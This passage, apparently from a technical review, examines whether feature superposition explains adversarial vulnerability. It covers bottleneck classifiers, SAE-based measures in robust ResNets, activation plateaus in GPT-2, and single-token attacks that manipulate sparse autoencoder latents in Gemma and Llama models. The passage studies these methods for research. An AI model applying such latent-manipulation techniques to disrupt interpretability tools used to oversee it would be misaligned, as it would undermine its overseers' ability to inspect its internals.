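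The final version trains the transformer and the bottleneck together. For each attack, it also compares two profiles across the classes other than the source and target, one calculated in the bottleneck and one in the input. If interference between class directions shapes the perturbation, the profiles should correlate. The CIFAR-10 results are for an L∞ budget of 2/255.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share kept under attack | Profile correlation |
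|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% | 0.16 |

The profile correlation supports the mechanism. On CIFAR-100 it also rises as the bottleneck narrows, from 0.34 with 100 dimensions to 0.61 with 20. The ResNet-50 results on CIFAR-10 are more persuasive because a general loss of accuracy can't explain the rise in correlation. Between 10 and 2 dimensions, the correlation rises from 0.33 to 0.80, while clean accuracy falls only from 97.2% to 94.5%.

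However, part of the rise is probably geometric. An attack has to move the hidden vector towards the target. In two dimensions, the vector can move in only one other direction, so the attack's effects on the remaining classes can't differ much from the prediction. In ten dimensions, the vector can move in nine other directions, which leaves more room for the effects to differ. One could allow for this by comparing each correlation with the correlation for random perturbations that also fool the model, as the replicators did for the toy task.

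The accuracy columns are harder to reconcile with superposition as the main cause. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the bottleneck doesn't force any classes to overlap, yet the attack still reduces accuracy from 89.1% to 13.8%. A slightly larger share of correct predictions survives the attack with the narrowest bottleneck, the reverse of the trend in the first version.

Stevinson and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same figures, arguing that adversarial vulnerability is not a result of reduced capacity. As the bottleneck narrows, accuracy on images with ordinary blur, noise or weather effects falls along with clean accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is low at every width. Their argument seems right, but accuracy under attack is just as insensitive to the amount of superposition in the bottleneck. The attack budget may be too large to reveal a difference, since nearly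 every model fails at it. Testing the jointly trained models with smaller budgets would settle whether superposition matters.

In the first version, perturbations made for a bottlenecked model changed the scores of the original transformer, which had no bottleneck, in a similar pattern, so they weren't just exploiting the added layer. But they didn't cause the original transformer to misclassify the images, so compression seems to have turned tolerable changes into errors. The original transformer could still be vulnerable to attacks made for it. Adding a ten-dimensional bottleneck left clean accuracy at 81%, but the resulting model lost about 90% of its correct predictions at a budget of 0.05.

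Such vulnerability can arise before the bottleneck. For a nonlinear network, replacing W with the Jacobian of the network up to the bottleneck makes the formula approximately correct for small perturbations. That Jacobian can have a large gain even when the class directions at the end are orthogonal. A linear classifier with no superposition gives a simple example. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values. If a score's weight vector has unit length and is spread evenly over these values, changing each value by 0.01 in the worst direction shifts the score by 0.55, while random changes of the same size typically shift it by about 0.01.

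Shared geometry is also a limited explanation for why attacks transfer between image classifiers. Transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged their classes similarly, often with cats near dogs, because the same pairs were hard to distinguish. When Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on about 15 million other images, accuracy was close to 100%, and the classes were evenly spaced in a different order each time. If attacks still transfer between these models, something other than the order of classes in the bottleneck must be the cause.

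### From classification back to reconstruction

The attack formula applies to the toy autoencoder almost unchanged. Replacing v_t − v_s with wⱼ, to raise one output instead of a margin, gives Wᵀwⱼ, the analytic attack that Elhage and colleagues used. The argument about transfer applies exactly. Rotating the hidden space leaves WᵀW unchanged, so two rotated copies of a toy autoencoder with the same biases give identical outputs and are vulnerable to identical attacks.

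The amount of damage depends much more on the loss. A classifier only needs the correct score to be the highest, so it can tolerate interference that a reconstruction loss would penalise. With two dimensions, a classifier reached 99.5% accuracy on eight classes, whereas the toy autoencoder fits five features at 90% sparsity. Interference that affects all scores equally, as in the triangle, doesn't harm a classifier, but every output of an autoencoder has to be correct. An antipodal pair is perfectly robust as a two-class classifier on the argmax task, but as an autoencoder it has a gain of 1.41 even with one gate open.

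The argmax model also lacks the toy autoencoder's ReLU and negative biases, which suppress small amounts of interference, so even a small amount of unequal interference shifts its margin. Its robustness comes from the size of the clean margin, so it is less robust on inputs whose top two outputs are close.

In a small study from the security company NCC Group, *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, Wilkinson and Anley trained one network to classify handwritten digits by two routes. One route passes a layer of 128 features directly to the final classifier. The other passes the same features through a toy autoencoder with two hidden dimensions before they reach the same classifier. Test accuracy was 95.8% by the direct route and 94.3% through the autoencoder.

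In the bottleneck, the features for the digit 5 lay between those for 3 and 0. Wilkinson and Anley drew a black-and-white image that combined a 3 with a 0. Before the bottleneck, it activated features for those two digits but none for 5. After the bottleneck, four features for 5 were active and the classifier labelled the image a 5, while the direct route favoured 3. The same happens in the hexagon, where full activity in classes 1 and 3 gives class 2 the highest score.

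The two routes differ only in the bottleneck, so the false 5 must come from compression. But the example comes from an unfinished draft that gives no success rate or perturbation budget. The change to the image is large and visible, and a 3 drawn over a 0 has no clearly correct label. Still, the example shows a way to use interference without gradients or precise control of pixels, by combining ordinary features that rarely occur together in the training data.

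## Trained networks examined with sparse autoencoders

The experimenter defines the features in a toy autoencoder, and the classes can stand in for features in a bottleneck classifier. The features inside an ordinary image classifier are unknown, so researchers can't write down WᵀW and have to estimate superposition indirectly. The two main studies train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a layer's activations and use some property of the SAE as a proxy for superposition in that layer. Their results conflict on how adversarial training affects superposition.

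Both studies also test the link in only one direction. Experimenters can adversarially train a real network and measure how the proxy for superposition changes, but apart from adding a bottleneck, they have no established way to change the amount of superposition and measure the effect on robustness. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this limitation.

### Reconstruction error in robust ResNet18 models

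Gorton and Lewis used four publicly available versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network. All were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One had standard training, and the others had adversarial training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. To compare reconstruction errors, they trained TopK SAEs, with K set to 8, 16 or 32, on the outputs of the network's four stages. At each K, the SAEs had lower error on more robust networks.

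They give three reasons to read this as a fall in superposition. More superposition means more features for an SAE of fixed size to learn. They argue that it also means more features are active on any one image. When directions are packed closely, the SAE has to either activate some latents falsely or leave out weak features. They standardised each model's activations before training the SAEs, so a simple difference in scale shouldn't explain the result.

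The layer widths that Gorton and Lewis report for ResNet18 appear to be wrong. They state that the four stages have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions, which are the widths of ResNet50, a deeper network of the same family. The stages of a standard ResNet18 have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. This discrepancy doesn't undermine the comparison between the four models if they all have the same widths. But each SAE has eight times as many latents as its layer has dimensions, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to know whether the SAE for the last stage has 4,096 latents or 16,384.

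### What else could lower the error

Gorton and Lewis say that the only alternative to their conclusion is that some other change lowers SAE error independently of superposition, and that they have no hypothesis for what that change could be. They add that their own hypothesis deserves credit for predicting a surprising result, even if someone later finds another explanation.

Adversarial training might lower an SAE's error by reducing the number of active features, even if superposition does not change. Suppose a layer gives every feature its own orthogonal direction, so it has no superposition, and 16 equally strong features are active on each image. An SAE with K = 8 can represent only half of them, so it leaves half of the squared activation unexplained. If adversarial training reduces the number of active features to 10, the same SAE leaves only a fifth unexplained, although the network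 still has no superposition.

Gorton and Lewis list the number of active features among the effects of superposition, but the relation is reversed in their own toy autoencoders, where the models with the fewest active features per input have the most superposition. An SAE with a small fixed K could well reconstruct those models better, and the proxy would then indicate less superposition in the models that have more. This would be easy to check because the true amount of superposition in those models is known.

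Other explanations are harder to rule out. Robust networks may discard fine texture, leaving activations that vary along fewer directions. Any compression method would then reconstruct those activations better, including principal component analysis, which can't represent superposition. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, and if a network has learned fewer distinctions, its activations may be easier to reconstruct for that reason alone. Standardising the activations doesn't rule out either possibility. A standard network whose training is stopped early, at the same accuracy as the robust one, would be a useful control.

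Elimadi would expect a real fall in superposition here, because dropping non-robust features means a layer of the same width has fewer features to represent. Elimadi leaves testing this on real networks with SAEs to future work.

A low error also doesn't show that an SAE has found the network's features. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. They conclude that untested confounds limit what the ResNet18 result can show about feature counts or interference.

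### More active latents on attacked images

If attacks exploit interference, an attacked image should activate more features than a clean one. Gorton and Lewis tested this using PGD and FGSM, the one-step L∞ attack. They measured L0, the number of active latents, on 100,000 images in each condition. They must have used their L1-penalized SAEs, because a TopK SAE has the same L0 on every input.

| Layer | Clean | One-step attack | PGD |
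|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Layer 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Layer 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Layer 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Layer 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

The effect of PGD grows with depth, from a 12% increase after the first convolution to a nearly threefold increase in layer 4. The effect of the one-step attack shrinks with depth, from 28% to 2%. In September 2025, Gorton and Lewis corrected a bug in their plotting code that had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images. Their text still describes increases of up to four times, but the largest ratio in the table is 2.8.

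The PGD column fits the idea that an attack starts with small changes that later layers amplify. The one-step column fits less well if those attacks succeeded, because they left L0 in the last stage almost unchanged. One-step attacks often fool networks that have had no adversarial training, but Gorton and Lewis don't report how often either attack succeeded. Comparing L0 between successful and failed attacks of the same kind would show whether the extra latents are related to the error.

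L0 can also rise without any interference. For example, a ReLU latent that receives 0.8 and has a bias of −1 is off. If an attack makes the activation vector 1.5 times as long without changing its direction, the latent receives 1.2 and turns on, although the mix of features is the same. PGD keeps pushing the loss upwards, so it may well produce unusually large activations in the last stage. The SAEs were trained on clean images, so their behaviour on such activations is hard to predict. Random changes to the activations, matched in length to those that PGD causes, would be a natural baseline.

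Even a real increase in active features wouldn't show where the interference happened. If an early layer wrongly encodes a dog as partly a boat, later layers will activate features for both, even if their own feature directions are orthogonal.

### Counting effective features

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Bereska and colleagues use an SAE to estimate how many features a layer represents. They add up each latent's activity over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives latent i a share pᵢ. The number of effective features, F, is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

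H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F = e^H

Superposition is then F/m, where m is the width of the layer, and a value above 1 means more effective features than neurons.

For example, four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If their shares are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%, H is 1.21 and F is 3.4. If one latent has 97% of the activity and the others have 1% each, F is only 1.2. In a layer with two neurons, these values correspond to 2, 1.7 and 0.6 features per neuron. Ecologists use the same formula to count the effective number of species in a habitat, because a rare species shouldn't count as much as a common one.

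Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. This isn't literally true of the second example, because four directions need four dimensions to be orthogonal, however unevenly the network uses them. F measures how evenly activity is spread over the latents and doesn't depend on their directions.

This matters for adversarial sensitivity because an attacker's gain depends on the features' directions, not on how often the features occur. Suppose a layer has 10 common features and 90 rare ones, and each rare feature accounts for 0.01% of the activity. F is then about 11, but an attacker who can change the input freely can use the overlaps among all 100 features.

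The measure does well on toy autoencoders with standard training. Bereska and colleagues trained 100 of them, with 20 features, five hidden dimensions and a wide range of sparsities, and calculated reference values from the weights. They then trained SAEs with 40 latents on the hidden activations alone. The SAE-based values had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values. Applying the squared-norm measure to the SAE weights gave values between 0.1 and 0.7, when the correct values were between 1 and 4.

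Bereska and colleagues also checked whether F keeps growing as the SAE gets larger. In a small network trained on parity problems, F levelled off when the L1 coefficient was 0.1 or higher. With a coefficient of 0.01, F kept growing because the SAE split single features into several latents. They therefore recommend comparing networks under identical SAE settings instead of trusting the absolute counts.

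Using identical SAE settings may not make feature counts comparable across networks. If a network's activations double in size, the squared error quadruples but the L1 penalty only doubles, so the penalty is half as strong relative to the error. Weak penalties can inflate F, so an adversarially trained network with larger activations could appear to have more features. Gorton and Lewis standardised activations to avoid such problems, but the SAE settings that Bereska and colleagues list don't include this step. The toy validation doesn't rule out the problem, because none of those 100 models had adversarial training.

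### When adversarial training adds features

Bereska and colleagues adversarially trained fully connected networks and small convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), with 2 to 10 classes and attack budgets up to 0.3. They also trained ResNet-18 models of several widths on CIFAR-10. They trained a separate SAE for each layer and measured F on clean and attacked inputs. If adversarial training always reduced superposition, F would fall in every layer of every network.

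| Setting | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Up to twice as many |
| Ten classes | Up to 60% fewer |
| One hidden layer, 8 units or filters | Fewer on every task |
| One hidden layer, 512 units or 64 filters | More, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18, first convolution and layer 1 | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18, layers 3 and 4 | Up to four times as many |

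For each network, they fitted a line to F against the training budget and divided its slope by the value of F without adversarial training. A normalised slope of 1 means that a budget of 0.1 raises F by 10%. They ranked the tasks from 1 (two classes) to 4 (ten classes), and each step up lowered the normalised slope by 0.745, with a standard error of 0.122. At a budget of 0.3, going from two classes to ten therefore lowers the change in F by about two thirds of F's value without adversarial training. The normalised slope also rose with network size, by 0.220 per unit of log capacity, with a standard error of 0.037.

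Their explanation is that a network with spare capacity (the "abundance" regime) can add defensive features, while a network already short of capacity ("scarcity") has to drop some features.

Extra features could make a network more robust by duplicating information. Suppose four separate inputs each carry the same information at the same strength. A network that represents only one of them has a gain of 1. A network that represents all four and averages them has a gain of √(4 × 1/16), or 0.5, so an attacker needs a perturbation twice as large to do the same damage. It is unknown whether the added features in these experiments are copies of this kind. Bereska and colleagues suggest training a single SAE on a standard and a robust model together to see whether new features supplement the old ones or replace them.

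In the smallest networks, the feature count F might fall because the network has learned little. A network with eight hidden units may fail to learn a ten-class task when trained against adversarial perturbations of up to 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1. Comparing each count with the network's clean and robust accuracy would distinguish this failure from a trade of features for robustness.

The analysis pools clean and attacked measurements from the same network as if they were independent observations, which makes the trends look more certain than they are. Bereska and colleagues also report that the slope is lower on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST by 1.467 ± 0.156, with a t statistic of −2.405. If 0.156 were the standard error, t would be about −9.4. The reported t statistic is consistent with the reported p-value of 0.047 and effect size, so the difference between the datasets is probably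 real but less precise than ± 0.156 suggests.

### The ResNet-18 result

Widening ResNet-18 has the largest effect. When its width increases eightfold, the slope rises by about 65, to nearly 80. At a budget of 8/255, which is common for CIFAR-10, a slope of 80 would multiply F by about 3.5. At a quarter of the original width, adversarial training barely changes the total.

However, this total is an average that gives more weight to layers with more parameters. In a standard ResNet-18, layer 4 holds about three quarters of the parameters, while the first convolution and layer 1 together hold just over 1%, so the average mostly reflects layer 4. An unweighted average would give much more weight to the early layers, where F falls by up to half. There are also only four widths, and the appendix leaves some doubt about what they are, because it lists both a ResNet-18 whose first convolution has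 64 channels and a variable-width version that starts from 16.

The explanation also can't account for the opposite changes in early and late layers with a single ratio of task difficulty to capacity, because both changes occur in one network trained on one task. Bereska and colleagues suggest that early layers process low-level patterns that attackers can easily exploit, whereas late layers represent meaning and can expand safely. That is plausible, but it is an additional hypothesis about depth that the ratio doesn't predict.

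They acknowledge other patterns that don't fit. Three-class networks often gain features at a budget of 0.1 and lose them at 0.3, and fully connected networks sometimes have fewer features with two classes than with three. Nobody has an independent measure of how much capacity a task demands, so for now "abundance" and "scarcity" mostly describe whether the number of features rose or fell.

### Whether the regimes reconcile the two studies

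| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | SAE error at fixed K | Entropy of latent activity |
| SAE | TopK, 8 latents per dimension, standardised activations | L1 penalty, 4 latents per dimension |
| Network | ResNet18 | Small networks and ResNet-18 |
| Task | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 2 to 10 classes |
| After adversarial training | Lower error | More or fewer effective features |

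The regimes could reconcile the results if Gorton and Lewis studied a case of scarce capacity. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and is hard for a network as small as ResNet18, so adversarial training should reduce the number of features. CIFAR-10 has only 10 classes and leaves the same architecture with capacity to spare, so the number should rise.

This is possible, but it explains the results after the fact. It also assumes that the two proxies would agree on the same network, which they may not. Suppose a standard layer has 40 equally used features, 16 of which are active on each image, and a robust layer has 80, of which 8 are active. F doubles from 40 to 80. But an SAE with K = 8 misses half of the active features in the standard layer and none in the robust one, so, ignoring interference, its error falls from a half to zero. Gorton and Lewis would report less superposition in the robust layer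 because the error is lower, and Bereska and colleagues would report more because F is higher. Both sets of measurements could be correct, and they would appear to conflict only because two different quantities are called superposition.

Measuring F and the fixed-K error layer by layer on the same robust ImageNet models would show how far this explains the disagreement. The regimes could also be tested in a much wider network trained on ImageNet, where adversarial training should start to increase F.

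Rising feature counts contradict the strong version of the hypothesis, in which the amount of superposition determines vulnerability and robust training must always reduce superposition. They are compatible with the weaker claim that interference is one of the things attackers exploit. A network can add features and still become less sensitive, for example by arranging them in antipodal pairs or by averaging over copies. Bereska and colleagues leave the causal relation open. Shi and colleagues take a similar view of the two studies: controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but nobody has established how common the mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

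### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

Experiments on language models might suggest instead that networks tolerate interference well. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim (2024) changed the activations in an early layer of GPT-2 small and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. When he moved a real activation in a random direction, the predictions barely changed until the activation had turned by about 40 degrees. When he started from a random artificial activation, drawn with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions changed immediately. Real activations thus seem to sit on plateaus, regions where moving the activation has little effect on the predictions.

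Heimersheim suggests that the network corrects errors. If it computes with features in superposition, a little interference is always present, and the network must suppress it before it builds up over many layers. The negative biases in the toy autoencoder also suppress interference, on a smaller scale. A random change spreads thinly over thousands of features and pushes few of them past their thresholds. He also warns that the result may be partly trivial, because GPT-2 behaves oddly on activations unlike those it normally produces.

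A wide plateau in random directions says little about the worst direction. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions in this layer, and a random direction has a typical component of 1/√768, or about 0.036, along any particular one. A random change of length 50, roughly the distance between two real activations, therefore moves the activation by only about 1.8 along the direction an attacker would choose. The model could tolerate nearly all changes of length 50 and still fail at a length of 2 in a few directions. (For random changes that follow the covariance of real activations, as Heimersheim's did, the exact factor differs, because they favour some directions over others.)

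Heimersheim found that moving towards another real activation changed the predictions sooner than moving in a random direction, which he took as a sign that the model is more sensitive along its own features. In a follow-up, Daniel Lee (2024) found a flaw in the comparison. Moving towards another activation also removes some of the original one, which has a large effect of its own. Lee instead moved along the difference between two unrelated activations. Over about two million tokens, differences between real activations had barely more effect than differences between artificial ones with matching covariance. Heimersheim has since said that he is less confident in the original result.

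Lee also moved activations along the directions of SAE latents. These directions had more effect than completely random ones, but whether they had more effect than covariance-matched ones depended on the type of SAE and its L0. Lee notes that the study relies mainly on averages, assuming that important directions change the output more on average. This is a reasonable way to look for directions the model uses. However, an average over two million tokens can stay low even if a few combinations of input and direction change the output completely, and an attacker would look for those combinations.

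Both experiments also change activations directly, whereas someone attacking a language model can usually change only its input text. The attacker may be unable to produce the most damaging activation that way, or may produce it by replacing a single word.

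## Sparse autoencoders under input perturbations

A change to a prompt affects an SAE's latents in two steps. The language model's activation changes from h to h + δ, and the SAE then encodes the new activation into different latents. The latents may therefore change a lot because δ is large, or because the SAE is overly sensitive to a small δ. Only oversensitivity would be a weakness of the SAE itself.

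### How the encoder responds to a small shift

Before the activation function, latent i has a score aᵢ = eᵢ·h + bᵢ, where eᵢ is row i of W_enc. As long as no latent switches on or off, the encoder Jacobian is

J = D W_enc

where D keeps only the rows of the active latents. The toy autoencoder's Jacobian has the same form, with gates on its outputs instead of on latents.

A shift δ changes the score of latent i by at most |eᵢ| times the length of δ, where eᵢ is the latent's encoder direction, however many similar latents the SAE contains. Similarity matters when several latents are active together. If two of them have unit-length encoder directions with cosine similarity c, a shift along their shared direction changes both scores, and the length of the combined change is √(1 + c) times the length of δ. This factor is 1 for orthogonal latents and nearly 1.41 for near-duplicates. For a group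 of K near-duplicates, it is about √K. SAEs do learn near-duplicates. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) reports that the highest similarity between two latents was 1.000 in TopK SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Thresholds and a four-latent example

The Jacobian leaves out what happens when a latent switches. Under JumpReLU, latent i switches when its score crosses its threshold θᵢ, which takes a shift of length at least |aᵢ − θᵢ| / |eᵢ|. Under TopK, latent i loses its place to latent j when their scores cross, which takes a shift of at least

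(aᵢ − aⱼ) / |eᵢ − eⱼ|

*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) describes the same difference geometrically. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, whereas a TopK latent is active in a wedge whose edges depend on the other latents.

Consider a TopK SAE with K = 2, four latents and zero biases. Its input activation moves from (1, 0.02) to (1, −0.02), a shift of 4% of the activation's length.

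| Latent | Encoder direction | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.812 | 0.788 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.020 | −0.020 |

No score changes by more than 0.04, but latent 3 replaces latent 2. The latent vector moves by 1.15, about 29 times the length of the input shift, although the Jacobian at the starting point has a gain of only 1.34. A JumpReLU SAE with every threshold at 0.8 would make the same swap. With a plain ReLU, latent 4 would switch off, but the latent vector would move by only 0.04.

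Latents 2 and 3 also show how similarity can protect a TopK SAE. A shift along (1, 0) raises both scores equally, so their order stays the same. JumpReLU lacks this protection, so with thresholds at 0.8, a shift of 0.04 along (1, 0) switches latent 3 on, and the opposite shift switches latent 2 off.

### Changing one token

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (presented at the language-processing conference EACL), Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) measured how far an attacker can change an SAE's latents by altering or adding a single token (a word or piece of a word). They tested JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and TopK SAEs on Llama 3 8B. The texts came from four datasets: harmful and harmless requests, business and sports headlines, positive and negative film reviews, and sentences about art and science.

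Each test starts from an original text and an unrelated one. An untargeted attack is designed to make the latents as different as possible from those of the original, while a targeted attack is designed to make them resemble those of the unrelated text. Either type can be used to change the whole set of latents or to switch a single latent on or off.

For the whole set, Li and colleagues define the concept overlap ratio. If I_k(f) is the set of the k strongest latents in f, the ratio for two texts with latents f and f′ is

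|I_k(f) ∩ I_k(f′)| / k

where k is the number of latents active on the unrelated text. In the four-latent example, k is 2 and one latent survives the shift, so the ratio is 50%. The measure ignores how strongly the shared latents are active. It also uses the same k for every text in a test, so with a JumpReLU SAE, whose L0 varies, it can leave out active latents or include inactive ones.

A gradient-guided search over possible tokens found the changes. The results below are for Gemma 2 9B on the dataset of harmful requests, and the other models and datasets showed similar trends.

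| Target of the attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Whole set, untargeted | Overlap with the original falls to roughly 20–30% |
| Whole set, targeted | Overlap with the unrelated text nearly doubles, from below 30% |
| Single latent, targeted | Over 60% of the chosen latents switch |
| Single latent, untargeted, switching on | Consistently fails |

Switching latents off was easier than switching them on and succeeded about 90% of the time. Attempts to switch on the latents with the lowest scores on the original text consistently failed. Li and colleagues suspect that many of these latents are dead, meaning no input activates them. In the targeted tests, every latent chosen for switching on was already active on the unrelated text, so none of them could be dead.

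The unrelated texts already had an overlap of about 20–30% with the originals at the start, although Li and colleagues selected those pairs for low overlap. Two random sets of 100 latents out of 131,072 would share less than 0.1% on average. The unrelated texts probably shared so many more because some latents are active on most text and every prompt in the study ended with the same short instruction.

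These percentages are averages over attacks at every position in the text. An attacker would choose the most damaging position, which would have a larger effect than the average. Li and colleagues also expect more computing power to produce stronger attacks.

The size of the perturbation budget is harder to judge. The headlines are only 5 to 10 tokens long, so one token can be a fifth of the text. Li and colleagues treat a single-token change as small by assuming that meaning changes roughly in proportion to the number of edited tokens. But replacing "safe" with "unsafe" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and preserve it. Some of the change in the latents may therefore be a correct response to a change in meaning.

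### What ordinary edits do

Li and colleagues also had another language model replace one word in each text with a synonym, without trying to affect the latents. The overlap with the original fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and SAE. An ordinary edit accounts for about 30 points of the drop, and the attack adds about 45 more. A random, unrelated word would be a closer baseline than a synonym, because it would show how much of those 45 points comes from the search and how much would come from any word that doesn't fit.

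The contrast is much sharper for single latents. The synonyms changed none of the latents chosen for the test, while the attack could usually switch off the ones that were strongest on the original text.

In the threshold analysis, a small shift changes the weakest active latents first. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, using TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. They measured each latent's sensitivity, the probability that a latent active on a text is still active on a paraphrase, so a higher value means a more stable latent. They ranked active latents by how far their scores were above the cutoff. Of those closest to it, 94.1% dropped out under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest away.

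Increasing K made rare latents (those active on between 0.5% and 5% of activations) less stable.

| K | Sensitivity of rare latents | Inputs with a gap below 0.01 at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

The gap in the last column is the difference between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one. A larger K admits weaker latents, whose scores lie closer together. It also lowers the reconstruction error, so the SAE that fits the activations best has the least stable rare latents. The number of latents made little difference, with averages within two percentage points of each other. Huang and colleagues trained the SAEs on the activations of single tokens but measured sensitivity on averages over all the tokens in a text, so the rates may be different for single tokens.

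Adding information to a text also removes latents. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put adjectives in front of nouns and read the latents at the noun. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents disappeared, and more did as the number of adjectives grew. If latents were a simple list of properties, "yellow shovel" would keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports that adding context or wrapper text around a prompt changed the active latents more than two kinds of local edit did.

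Bolik and colleagues also looked at the scores of lost latents that had been active in earlier layers. At the noun, about 80% of these scores were near zero and few were strongly negative. They conclude that the adjective usually removes support for a latent instead of suppressing it. However, a score near zero after the edit doesn't show that the latent was close to its threshold beforehand, so these losses could reflect large changes in the activation.

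Latents with good labels can also be unstable. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested whether latents activate on new texts similar to those that normally activate them. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on 50% or less of the new texts, including 23 that activated on 20% or less.

### Whether the SAE is the fragile part

Li and colleagues argue that their attacks leave the language model's activations largely intact. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe, a classifier based on one direction in the activations, to detect one broad concept, such as whether a request is harmful. The probes were at least 90% accurate on the original texts, and their false negative rates were 0 to 4.5 percentage points higher on attacked texts. The models' summaries of attacked texts also rarely reflected the inserted token.

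This shows that one broad concept survives the attack, but the activations may still have moved a lot. As with the random changes to GPT-2's activations, a large shift can have only a small component along a given direction, such as the one a probe uses. The concepts are also easy to preserve, since changing one word leaves most of a harmful request intact.

The number of latents lost suggests that the activations moved considerably. In a hypothetical JumpReLU SAE, 100 active latents have orthogonal unit-length directions and equal scores, each twice its threshold. Switching off 75 of them means halving their scores, which takes a shift of 43% of the activation's length. Real latents overlap and many are closer to their thresholds, so a smaller shift might be enough, but the probes can't measure the actual shift.

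The variation across layers and models also suggests that the language model contributes to the sensitivity. In deeper layers, untargeted attacks were more effective and targeted attacks were less effective. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's representations rather than the SAEs. Texts altered to attack one model's latents also disturbed another model's latents, though less. The two models' SAEs were trained separately, so the quirks of one SAE can't fully explain this effect.

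A direct test would measure how far attacks and synonyms shift the activation (the length of δ), then shift clean activations by the same lengths in other directions. If an attack removes many more latents than a control shift of equal length, it is exploiting the SAE. One could also check how well the SAE reconstructs the attacked activation. If the reconstruction is as good as before, the new latents may fairly describe an activation that has really changed.

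Conclusions about what SAE latents respond to can change when the perturbations being compared are matched in size. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) studied SAEs trained on models of EEG (brain-wave) recordings. The SAE latents seemed to respond especially to the removal of alpha waves, but much of that selectivity disappeared when the control edits distorted the recordings by the same amount. The study didn't test language models.

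### Superposition and what an SAE can recover

Li and colleagues neither vary nor measure superposition in the language model. Their results show that latents are fragile, but not that superposition makes them so. A theoretical link comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, who ask when an SAE can recover a network's features from activations of the form h = Wx. Their SAE has tied weights, no biases and no sparsity penalty. If it has at least n latents and the features form antipodal pairs or polygons, they conclude that the transpose of W is an optimal encoder, apart from the order of the latents and any unused ones. With a ReLU, the latents are then

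f = ReLU(Wᵀh) = ReLU(WᵀWx)

which is the output of a toy autoencoder without biases. The derivatives of the latents with respect to the features are therefore DWᵀW, so this SAE inherits the interference that it was meant to remove.

In one of their examples, feature 1 has its own dimension and features 2 and 3 are an antipodal pair. Feature values of (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) give latents of (0.5, 0.2, 0). The SAE reconstructs h perfectly, but the squared error on the features is 1.28. Raising feature 3 from 0.8 to 1.1 switches latent 2 off and latent 3 on, even though both features are strongly active throughout. A better SAE couldn't avoid this, because the network maps feature values of (0.5, 0.2, 0) to exactly the same h as the original ones.

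Cui and colleagues prove that recovery succeeds when almost every input has at most one active feature and no two features have a positive inner product. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can meet the second condition, so the result covers at most two features per dimension and excludes even the pentagon, which has five features in two dimensions. Shi and colleagues also point out that a sparse dictionary assumes each feature is a single direction, so it may not fit a curved feature.

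The optimality claim also needs a qualification, because the transpose of W can't be optimal for every wide ReLU SAE. A ReLU SAE with at least 2m latents and no sparsity penalty can reconstruct every activation perfectly, whatever the features are, by using one positive and one negative latent for each coordinate axis. The transpose doesn't always achieve this for three features in a triangle. In Cui and colleagues' example, with feature values of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), it leaves a squared error of 0.03.

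Antipodal pairs cause a related problem for tests of recovery. Researchers usually count a feature as recovered if some latent's direction is close enough to it, ignoring the sign. A latent for one member of an antipodal pair therefore also matches the other member, even though it can't respond to that member because the encoder passes only positive scores. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) traces some causally inert matches to this combination of ignoring the sign and passing only positive scores, and others to competition under TopK.

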